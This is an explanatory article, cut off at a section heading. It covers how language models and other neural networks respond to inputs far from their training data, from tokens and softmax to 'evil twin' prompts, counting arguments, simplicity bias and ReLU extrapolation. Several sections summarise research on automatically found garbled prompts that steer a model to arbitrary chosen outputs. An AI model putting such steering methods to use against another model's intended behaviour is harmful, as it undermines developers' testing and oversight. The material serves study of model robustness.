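# How neural networks behave on inputs far from their training data

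## What it means to be far from the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a picture or a piece of text into an output. Developers train the network by running it on many examples, scoring its outputs, and changing the weights in small steps to improve the scores. The trained network produces an output for every input it can accept, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. For instance, an image classifier will label television static, and a language model, which is a network that predicts text, will continue a page of random characters.

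A network's *input space* is the set of all inputs it can accept. For a language model, that means every string up to its maximum length. Its *training distribution* is the kinds of input it was trained on and how often each occurred. Training covers only a tiny fraction of the input space, and it is an open question whether outputs elsewhere have a consistent structure that people can interpret or are arbitrary by-products. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which outputs on unfamiliar inputs moved towards a predictable value, in contrast to the conventional view that networks behave erratically and overconfidently on such inputs.

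Developers can test a model on only a tiny sample of inputs before release, so they need to know whether behaviour on that sample predicts behaviour elsewhere. If odd-looking strings had stable meanings of their own, a model could pass every test written in ordinary language and still respond systematically to strings no tester would think to type.

### From a string to an output

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines tokens as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. Common words have their own tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare words into pieces and, in the extreme, into single characters or bytes, as the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain. The textbook chapter *Tokenizers* lists the ability to convert every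 possible string into tokens as a design requirement. The network can therefore receive a string like "xq7#vv" as well as a word like "lighthouse", though "xq7#vv" is split into more tokens.

The network then looks up an *embedding* for each token, the list of numbers that represents it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and works with lists of 16,384 numbers, according to the textbook chapter *Transformers*. Layer after layer transforms these lists, and the numbers that the internal layers compute along the way are the network's *activations*. The end product is a set of *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits *u* into probabilities:

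p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four possible words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model outputs one token, adds it to the input and runs again.

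This procedure always produces an answer, because softmax turns any logits from the last layer into positive probabilities that sum to one. A reply such as "I don't recognise that" is itself a continuation, and it appears only if training has made its tokens probable.

### What training touches

Most of a language model's training is predicting the next token in existing text. At each position the network receives the true preceding tokens, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the next word is "all" and the network gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.82; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Training shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. In instruction tuning, developers apply the same kind of loss to instructions paired with correct responses.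 In preference alignment, a reward-based algorithm trains the model to produce continuations that people marked as better and avoid those they rejected.

At every stage of training, the loss or reward used to adjust the weights is computed from particular inputs: passages in the corpus, instructions in a set, or conversations with ratings. If "xq7#vv" appears in none of them, no loss or reward measures the network's response to it. That response still changes during training because the network uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment that improves a sentence about lighthouses also slightly changes the output for "xq7#vv". Behaviour on inputs outside the training data is therefore a side effect of training, and the dispute is about what kind of side effect it is.

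A single token can also be far from the training data. A *glitch token* is in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the training text, so training barely adjusted its embedding.

### Far inputs and unrewarded inputs

Unrewarded inputs and far inputs are easy to confuse. An *unrewarded input* is one for which training never computed a loss or a reward, so it never directly shaped the network's response to that input. A *far input*, called "far out-of-distribution" in the literature, is unlike any input that is likely under the training distribution.

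An input can be absent from a model's training data without being far from it. A model whose training ended last month has never seen this morning's newspaper article, but the article's vocabulary, grammar and subjects resemble those of millions of articles it did train on. Responding well to the article is ordinary generalisation, without which a language model would be useless. A long string of random characters is usually both absent and far, though some random-looking strings are familiar in kind because web pages are full of serial numbers and hash codes. An input can also be far from the rest of the training data even though the model trained on it, as when a corpus includes a single corrupted file.

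Someone with the full training records can say whether an input is unrewarded, but its distance from the training data is harder to define. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts by defining everything in the input space outside the training distribution as out-of-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lets the choice of distribution depend on the application. Neither definition ranks inputs by how far out they lie. Work on image classifiers often adds a rough division into near and far inputs. In *COOkeD* (2025), near inputs differ from the training data only in meaning, while far inputs also differ in appearance. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of a fox would be near and a charcoal sketch of a fox would be farther away.

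Kang and colleagues measured distance by training a small network to distinguish the training inputs from a set of test inputs. The score is the network's average confidence that the test inputs were test inputs. A score of 0.5 means the network cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The measure is workable for comparing datasets, but it cannot rise once separation is perfect, so it cannot rank static against even stranger inputs. It also measures how recognisable a difference is, which is not quite the same as how large it is. A small watermark on every test picture, for example, could push the score close to 1. There is no agreed scale for text, so claims about "far" strings need to be read with the particular strings in mind. A sentence with its words shuffled keeps all its vocabulary and is much closer to ordinary text than a sequence of random tokens.

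### One string, three explanations

Suppose someone types "pharvo tirrel lumq" into a language model and it continues with a clear paragraph about lighthouses. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) reports real strings of this kind, which are garbled but draw much the same answers as plain English requests. Such a string is called a *machine-found prompt* here because an automatic search found it by looking for text that makes a model produce a chosen output. Papers also use the names autoprompt, optimized prompt, evil twin and unnatural language.

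Melamed and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to decide whether two prompts produce the same answers. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P − log Q over outputs drawn from P, and it is zero when the two are the same. If one prompt leads to "yes" and "no" with equal probability (P) and another leads to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 (Q), the divergence is about 0.51.

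The lighthouse paragraph could be an accident, since some of the many possible strings will happen to push the logits towards lighthouse words. In that case, nothing more general follows from it. The input could also contain pieces of real words. "Phar" begins both Pharos, the ancient lighthouse at Alexandria, and *phare*, the French word for a lighthouse, and "lum" begins "luminous", so the tokenizer may have produced fragments that the network could use. Or the model could treat "tirrel" as meaning "lighthouse", as part of a private code that nobody designed.

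One good continuation is not conclusive. Five checks, called the *coherence tests*, provide more evidence. The table includes two other nonsense words, "osmel", which behaves like "tirrel" in other strings, and "quenna", which leads the model to write about storms when given alone.

| Test | What passing would look like | What failing would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response repeat? | Of 100 sampled continuations, 90 concern lighthouses, whether the string follows a recipe or a line of computer code | Five concern lighthouses; the others wander between football, tax and cookery |
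| Does it survive substitution of near-synonyms? | "pharvo osmel lumq" still gives lighthouses | The swap gives another subject, or noise |
| Does it combine with others? | "pharvo tirrel lumq quenna" gives a lighthouse in a storm | The longer string gives neither lighthouse nor storm |
| Does it carry over to new tasks? | A question about the usual height of a "pharvo tirrel lumq" gets an answer in tens of metres | The model treats the string as a surname or a typing error |
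| Does it carry over to other models? | A model from another developer also writes about lighthouses | The other model writes about something else |

Each test can mislead if run carelessly. For example, repeated output is uninformative under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable token, because the same input then produces the same text even if the input is nonsense. Repetition is informative only if the experimenter samples tokens according to their probabilities or changes the text around the string.

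Substitution tests rely on near-synonyms, which are hard to define in a string with no dictionary. For each token in a machine-found prompt, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, collected all the replacements that left the continuation unchanged and measured whether they resembled one another in meaning. Some tokens had only a few related replacements, as a word with a meaning would, while others had hundreds of unrelated ones. If the continuation stays the same after *any* substitution at a given position, the string has not passed the test there, because the token carries little specific information.

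Tests of new tasks can be misleading if familiar words remain in the input. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned short passages into unreadable versions and asked several models plain English questions about them. As a baseline, they used the same passages with the words shuffled and stray characters inserted. Without that baseline, a correct answer might show only that a few keywords had survived the garbling.

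Success on other models is ambiguous because developers draw on much the same web text, so two models may have learned the same response from the same source. Failure on other models doesn't rule out a code, since the code could be specific to one model.

All five tests also need a control string, such as "morvil tesk dranq". A network that gave the same bland answer to everything unfamiliar would give that answer on every repeat and after every substitution, and a similar network might well do the same. Unless the control draws a different response, we can't learn anything specific to "pharvo tirrel lumq" from these results.

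### Default behaviour, inherited structure, sub-language

That bland answer is one of three findings the evidence could support. Under *default behaviour*, a network's outputs become more alike as its inputs get further from the training data. Kang and colleagues compare these outputs with the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network could not see its input. For a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs with the logarithmic loss described above, that output is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. For a language model, it would be the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text, whatever the prompt. Their experiments covered classification and regression, mostly on images, so applying the idea to language models is an extrapolation. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose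 to mislead the network.

*Inherited structure* means that features learned from ordinary data go on working when the input is odd. On this explanation, the lighthouse paragraph would come from "phar" and "lum", and "tirrel" alone would have no effect. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found support for this in machine-found prompts, whose effect depended largely on the final token and a few loosely related keywords. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern when the researchers cut and altered them in the same ways. Inherited structure need not involve recognisable fragments. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated a model's logits for one prompt by a weighted sum of its logits for unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. Using the same weights, they could generate a coherent continuation of the original prompt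 while querying the model only on the nonsensical ones. This regularity is a property of the whole collection of responses and does not give any single nonsense prompt a meaning.

A *sub-language* would be a set of strings outside ordinary language that pass the coherence tests for one or more models. One working string is not enough, because the strings must combine with each other. Heavily disguised English could also pass all five tests, so a sub-language is hard to distinguish from structure inherited from ordinary language. The natural way to separate them is to remove every recognisable fragment and test again. Duan and colleagues did something close to this when they barred the original words from their search, and the resulting strings worked much less well. That result favours inherited structure, but not decisively, because they suspect that better search methods would find strings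 that are both stranger and more effective.

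## Arguments from the size of the input space

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens. Each position in a string can hold any of them, so there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token strings. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ different ten-token strings, because at most one starts at each token. Training therefore covers fewer than one in 10³⁶ of the possible strings.

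The share of possible strings that the training text can contain falls quickly as the strings get longer. The text is long enough to contain all 10¹⁰ strings of two tokens, but at most 1.5% of the 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens.

Most sensible sentences are missing from the training text too. If a writer has about 50 reasonable choices for each next token, there are about 10¹⁷ sensible ten-token strings, over six thousand times as many as the training text could hold. Most of them, like this morning's newspaper article, are unrewarded but not far from the training data. But sensible strings make up only one in 10³³ of all possible ten-token strings, so picking tokens at random will almost never produce one. The dispute is about how networks respond to the strings that aren't sensible.

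Training cannot have set the response to each of so many possible strings individually, which suggests that the responses are arbitrary. But a network is also far too small to store an arbitrary response to each string, which suggests that the responses follow some rule.

### Many functions fit the same training data

Changing a trained model's answer to a string that never occurred in training leaves its training loss unchanged. The same is true of any combination of changes to unseen strings, so a vast number of functions fit the training data equally well but disagree on almost all inputs. If the inputs vary continuously, there are infinitely many such functions.

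Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, gave this point a precise form for noisy data. They considered two candidate functions that nearly agree on a training window, meaning the range of inputs that training covers, and that may differ by any amount outside it. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions inside the window, n the number of observations, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Somebody has to work out from the observations which function produced them. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the two functions their chance of being right is no higher than

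Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 observations, the limit is 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. With a million observations it rises above 0.999999, so more data can separate functions that differ slightly inside the window. If the functions agree exactly there, the limit stays at 0.5 however much data there is.

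Their example compares the sine function with a polynomial that approximates it, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π the two curves are almost the same. At π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 0.007. At 3π the sine is 0 again, but the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a small network on noiseless values of sin x for x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the average size of the true values, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. They then gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x, and the error was 0.3% in both ranges. Sine and cosine repeat every 2π, so each point outside the training range gave the network the same inputs as a point inside it.

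Other results from the same experiment suggest that a network's behaviour far from its training data is not arbitrary, despite the 155.9% error. A network trained on the polynomial had an error of 154.3% when scored against the sine, almost the same as the network trained on the sine. Against the polynomial, both had errors of about 100%. Similar scores don't prove that the two networks produced identical curves, but the sine-trained network's output was smooth and eventually levelled off, following neither function. TimesFM, a model already trained on many time series, kept producing something close to a sine wave even when its data came from the polynomial.

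Both kinds of model therefore continued in a regular way because of their design or earlier training. The theorem limits what anyone can infer about the *correct* continuation. It doesn't imply that a particular network's continuation is irregular, and a string like "pharvo tirrel lumq" has no correct continuation.

### Too few bits for independent answers

A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. It would need 10⁵⁰ bits to store an independent yes-or-no answer for each of the 10⁵⁰ ten-token strings.

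A network with N bits of weights can compute at most 2ᴺ different functions, because its weights have at most 2ᴺ different settings. For every combination of yes and no answers on m strings to be possible, there must be at least 2ᵐ functions. So m cannot be larger than N, which here is 1.3 × 10¹¹. On any larger set of strings, some combinations of answers are impossible whatever the weights. The number of strings whose answers can be chosen freely is smaller still, because the same weights also have to predict ordinary text.

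A model must therefore reuse the same computations across enormous numbers of strings. Golowich and colleagues measured a case of the resulting dependence between outputs when they rebuilt one prompt's logits from weighted sums of the logits of unrelated prompts. The bit count does not show whether the shared computations follow a pattern that people could recognise.

### Simple functions take up more of the weight space

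Work on *simplicity bias* also shows that, although many functions may fit the same data, a network isn't equally likely to learn each of them.

The idea comes from a general result about rules that turn inputs into outputs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The string made by repeating 01 fifty times has low complexity because a short program can print it, but most strings of a hundred binary digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

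Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, reasoned as follows. Given a simple rule, a program can apply it to every possible input and count how often each output occurs. The program can then assign code words to the outputs, with the shortest codes for the most frequent ones. An output x with probability P(x) gets a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits. The rule and the code word together are enough to reconstruct x, so a frequent output always has a short description. It follows that an output without a short description cannot be frequent. In the form they use in practice,

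P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K(x) − b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity from compression software, because nobody can compute the true value in general, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling on the probability by a factor of about a thousand. There is no matching floor, so simple outputs can be rare as well. One of their test cases was the folding of short RNA molecules, where fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all sequences.

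Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the idea to neural networks. Here the "input" to the rule is a setting of the weights, and the "output" is the function the network computes with those weights. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which has 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set the weights at random up to 10¹⁰ times and recorded which function came out. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The frequent functions all had low complexity. From a curve fitted to the frequencies, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10¹⁰ samples can show only about ten of those directly.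 When they tested a larger network on 1,000 photographs, the more probable labellings were again the simpler ones.

This weakens the argument from underdetermination. If the chance that training finds a given function that fits the data is roughly proportional to the number of weight settings that produce it, training will usually find one with a simple continuation. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this condition as an informal assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a simple continuation can be wrong, like the curve that levelled off beyond π.

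A bigger difficulty in extending the result to strings and responses is that the bound applies only if the rule that maps inputs to outputs is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the rule that maps weights to functions, which is simple because a short program can describe a network's design. The rule that maps strings to responses in a *trained* model contains all 10¹¹ bits of the weights.

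Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 binary digits by a grid of random +1s and −1s, then turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign, a step that resembles a layer of a simple neural network. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs. But the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the particular numbers in the grid determined which outputs were frequent. A trained model could likewise give a few responses very often on random strings, with no reason for those responses to be simple.

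Later work doesn't settle the matter. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks among the systems that show simplicity bias, while *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats it as an open question which systems do.

### A short rule can have no usable pattern

Even a very short rule may not help anyone understand its outputs. A *pseudorandom function*, for example, is a short program with a secret key, perhaps 256 bits long. Without the key, no feasible test can distinguish its outputs from random ones.

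A program could encrypt each ten-token string with such a key and use the result to choose one of the 100,000 tokens as its reply. It would fit into a few kilobytes, far less than any language model, and give a definite answer for all 10⁵⁰ strings. But someone who had recorded its answers to a billion strings could predict the next one no better than by guessing. The program would pass the repetition test only because it is deterministic. It would fail the others, since no two tokens would act as near-synonyms and the reply to a combined string would be unrelated to the replies to its parts.

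So having too few bits for independent answers does not imply an interpretable pattern. Dingle and colleagues exclude rules of this kind from their bound. They require that a rule not produce a large share of outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can print but compression software fails to compress.

A real language model is very unlikely to contain a cipher that governs its responses to odd strings. A large enough network could implement one, but training changes the weights in small steps that improve text prediction, and scrambling the responses to unseen strings would not improve it. It is more plausible that the response to a far input depends on so many small interactions between weights that the only way to predict it is to run the network. Experiments would have to settle whether real models are like that, because the number of bits is the same either way.

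### One working string among 10²⁰

The size of the input space also affects how to interpret a single striking example. Suppose one ten-token string in 10³⁰ makes a model give a particular reply. Nobody would ever find such a string by typing at random, but 10²⁰ of them would exist.

The figure of one in 10³⁰ is what chance alone would give for a six-token reply, since a program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 10⁵ would produce any given reply of that length with probability one in (10⁵)⁶. If the program's random choices are fixed in advance, as they are in the pseudorandom program, about 10²⁰ strings trigger each six-token reply. Finding one of these strings is therefore no evidence of a language, because a responder with no structure at all has that many.

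By chance alone, no string would trigger a particular reply of twenty tokens, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ such replies and only 10⁵⁰ strings. The lighthouse paragraph is still weak evidence, because a language model's later tokens depend heavily on its earlier ones. The odd string only has to make the model produce the first few tokens, such as "The old lighthouse stood", and ordinary prediction supplies the rest. Also, almost any paragraph about lighthouses would have counted as a success.

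In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how often three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, produced rare outputs. They fed the models strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. They ran about 4.3 billion strings of each type through each model and counted how often each token in the vocabulary was the most probable next token. They then studied tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 strings and once in a billion. At the lower rate, 10⁵⁰ equally likely strings would include 10⁴¹ that trigger the output. This number is only an illustration, because the samples favoured certain tokens over others, but it shows that a rare output can still have a vast number of triggers in a space of this size.

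Triggers can be hard to find even when many exist. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs in the same range of rarity and report that searching through input strings often finds no trigger for the rarest. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no trigger exists.

With the encrypting program, no string would be closer to success than another, and finding a trigger with odds of one in 10³⁰ would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Automatic searches on neural networks succeed with far fewer because they can measure partial progress, such as a small rise in the target's logit after one token is changed. Their success is evidence that nearby strings tend to have related effects. This rules out complete arbitrariness, but it is far from showing that the strings form a language.

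### Counting the neighbours

We can't tell from the number of triggers whether they form a language or are scattered accidents. Suppose each of the ten positions in a string had 100 interchangeable tokens, as if every word in a sentence had 99 synonyms. The number of working strings would then be 100¹⁰, which is also 10²⁰.

The two cases differ in how the triggers are arranged. Any ten-token string has about a million neighbours that differ from it in one token. If there were 100 interchangeable tokens at each position, 990 of a trigger's neighbours would also work. If the same number of triggers were scattered at random, the expected number of working neighbours would be 10⁻²⁴, which is effectively none. Testing a few thousand substitutions would distinguish the cases, because about one in a thousand would work in the first case.

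This is why the substitution test is more informative than a second or third example of a working string. The replacement sets that Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues measured already rule out a random scatter for the prompts they studied. Positions where any token works still don't count as a pass.

### How many outputs a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked how much a few extra tokens can control a model's output. They called a target token *reachable* for a given passage of text if some short prompt, placed before the passage, makes the target the model's most probable next token. They searched automatically for prompts of up to ten tokens, using passages from Wikipedia and the models Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

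| Target token | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model already considered most probable | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token picked evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.43% in Falcon-7b |

The last row is the most informative because most tokens in the ranking are absurd continuations of the passage. The search found a prompt for nearly half of them. Some of the tokens the model had ranked least probable became the most probable after four or fewer tokens were added. Among the targets the search reached, the model's original ranking was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be.

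These results support the many-strings argument. If a search can find a short prompt for a large share of arbitrary outputs, finding one more is unremarkable. Bhargava and colleagues didn't test whether the prompts had stable meanings, so their experiment isn't evidence for or against a sub-language.

The 54% of cases that failed are harder to interpret. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are more than 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. The search tried a minute share of them, so the success rates are lower limits. But some targets may be unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit for self-attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. They split the layer's output into a part due to the added prompt and a part due to the fixed passage. If the passage shifts the output too far from the target's direction, no prompt of k tokens can cancel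 the shift. The amount that a prompt can cancel grows in proportion to k. This limit applies to nonsense prompts as much as to sensible ones, but the theorem covers only a single layer, so it doesn't show which tokens a whole model can never produce.

### Prompts that read as something else

A related experiment used *continuous prompts*, which are lists of embeddings that a developer trains directly while the model's weights stay fixed. These embeddings need not match those of any real tokens, so nobody can type such a prompt. To read one, people often replace each embedding with the token whose embedding is most similar.

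Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They trained each prompt both to do its task well and to keep its embeddings close to those of a text they had chosen. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of text.

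On four of the five tasks, the prompts read as the chosen text with an average word overlap of at least 94%, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with prompts that lacked the second goal. On the fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, the overlap was 86% and the drop was 2.3%. One prompt read exactly as a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits, yet it sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as prompts without the second goal. Texts that correctly described the task worked no better than irrelevant ones.

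This is again possible because so many prompts do the task that some also meet an unrelated requirement about which tokens they map to. Each token is the nearest match for a region containing infinitely many possible embeddings. Meeting the requirement reduced performance less in larger models. On one of the tasks, the drop was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

Typing the line of code into GPT-2 would not make it judge film reviews, because the code's tokens have fixed embeddings and the trained prompt used slightly different numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary token strings have equally unexpected effects. GPT-2's training used only embeddings that belonged to tokens, so the points between them are also unrewarded inputs. The experiment shows that a small step away from a familiar input can have a large and useful effect that the nearest readable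 text doesn't describe.

### Different internal states, same behaviour

A theorem from 2025 implies that a network almost never treats different strings as the same input, even if 10²⁰ of them lead to the same reply.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at a transformer's last token. The transformer computes its next-token logits from these activations. A function that always maps different inputs to different outputs is called *injective*. The theorem assumes a limited prompt length, smooth internal operations, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary training steps.

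The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. For the smooth operations the theorem requires, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume, so training doesn't make the two prompts' activations identical either. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

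They also looked for collisions in real models. They compared 100,000 prompts from encyclopaedia articles, web pages, code and other text, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no pair with the same activations. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. These prompts were natural text or natural text plus one token, so the tests included almost no inputs far from the training data. A separate experiment included about ten prompts of random tokens among 100, and an algorithm recovered all 100 exactly from the activations at every position.

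The theorem does not strictly hold on real computers, because they store numbers with limited precision. For this reason, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, describes the result as an idealisation. He found no collisions at normal precision or when he rounded activations to 8 bits, but he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when he rounded them to 4 bits. For long prompts, some collisions must exist even at normal precision. The model's last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. The vocabulary has 128,255 tokens, so there are more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible prompts of 3,900 tokens.

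Different activations can lead to the same output, so none of this conflicts with the many-strings argument. If one string gives "lighthouse" a logit of 5.01 and another gives it 5.02, and both give every other token a much lower logit, the model produces "lighthouse" both times even though its activations differ. With 10⁵⁰ strings and 10⁵ possible next tokens, each token is the most probable one for an average of 10⁴⁵ strings, however distinct their activations are.

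Injectivity isn't evidence of meaning either. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Encryption also gives different outputs for different inputs, and its outputs have no readable pattern. The theorem does remove one possible objection to the idea of a sub-language, that a network might discard the differences between nonsense strings before they could matter.

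### What is left for experiments to decide

These arguments are all compatible with default behaviour, inherited structure and a sub-language. Because of underdetermination, nobody can predict responses to far inputs from the training data alone, so any prediction must also draw on the network's design or on how training changes it. The bit count rules out a separate, freely chosen answer for every string, and simplicity bias makes some functions far more likely than others before training begins, but neither guarantees a pattern that people can interpret. The many-strings argument makes a single working string weak evidence for a language, so stronger evidence must come from testing how that string relates to its neighbours. Because of injectivity, the network almost always contains the information needed to tell those neighbours apart, whether or not its responses use that information systematically.

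## What the mathematics of networks says far from the data

A network's design and training method sometimes determine how it responds to inputs far from its training data. Most theorems about this apply to networks much simpler than a language model. Some of them seem to contradict each other because an input can be far from the training data either by being larger than anything in it or by being more unusual.

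### Straight lines that never end

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. If the network has a single input x, each unit in its first layer switches on or off at one point. Between switching points the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a straight line. With more inputs, the pieces are regions of the input space, and the output is linear within each region. A finite network has a finite number of pieces, so the outermost ones extend infinitely far.

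Six units are enough for a rough copy of x² between −3 and 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(−x − 1) + 2·ReLU(−x − 2)

This function equals x² at every whole number from −3 to 3 and stays within 0.25 of it in between. Above x = 2, the first three units are on, the other three are off, and no unit switches again. The output there is 5x − 6, which gives 44 at x = 10, where x² is 100. More units would improve the fit inside the range but hardly help outside it. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so even a very close fit would continue along the line 6x − 9 and give 51 at x = 10.

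Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained twelve-unit networks on this curve with between 5 and 150 data points. The error inside the range fell about eightfold as the data increased, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the breakpoints, and nothing in it favored a breakpoint at x = 5 or x = 8.

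Continuing in a straight line is sometimes correct. For example, the function |x| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extends the function beyond that interval with almost no error.

Counting a ReLU network's linear pieces shows only that its output eventually becomes straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network straightens quickly. At distance t from the origin in any direction, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network with random starting weights of a certain scale and infinitesimal training steps, a setting known as the neural tangent kernel regime. In their tests of ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted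 to the outputs just outside the training data always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Xu and colleagues also proved that such a network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if it has enough training examples and their inputs cover every direction from the origin. When some directions were missing, for example because one input was always positive in training, their networks extrapolated badly even on linear targets.

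Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that a one-input network with tanh or sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, approaches a constant exponentially fast on either side of its training range. This explains why the output of Aguilar and colleagues' sine-trained network, which had tanh units, levelled off. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. In one test by Rocha and colleagues, the output of a GELU network trained on x² kept growing in both directions, but only linearly. At x = 200 it was about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000.

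All these continuations are regular, and someone who knows the type of unit can predict their general shape.

### Certainty far along a ray

For classifiers, straight-line continuation leads to extreme confidence. Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor α moves the input along a ray from the origin. The input eventually stays inside one outer piece, where every logit is a straight-line function of α. Unless the top two logits have the same slope, the gap between them grows in proportion to α. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.1α, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

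Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every starting input, the probability of one class tends to 1 as the input is multiplied by a growing factor α. The theorem requires piecewise linear units. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in a linear region that extends to infinity, a condition trained networks almost always meet. Finally, inputs must be able to grow without limit. As Hein and colleagues point out, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images.

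The certainty comes from this design, not from classification in general. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose units respond according to how close the input is to stored training points. Such a network gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those points.

A ReLU classifier gives the same label to every sufficiently scaled-up copy of an input, so it would pass a crude repetition test along a ray. But it would pass whatever the input depicted, because its outputs change linearly with scale once the scale is large enough.

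### Drift towards a default answer

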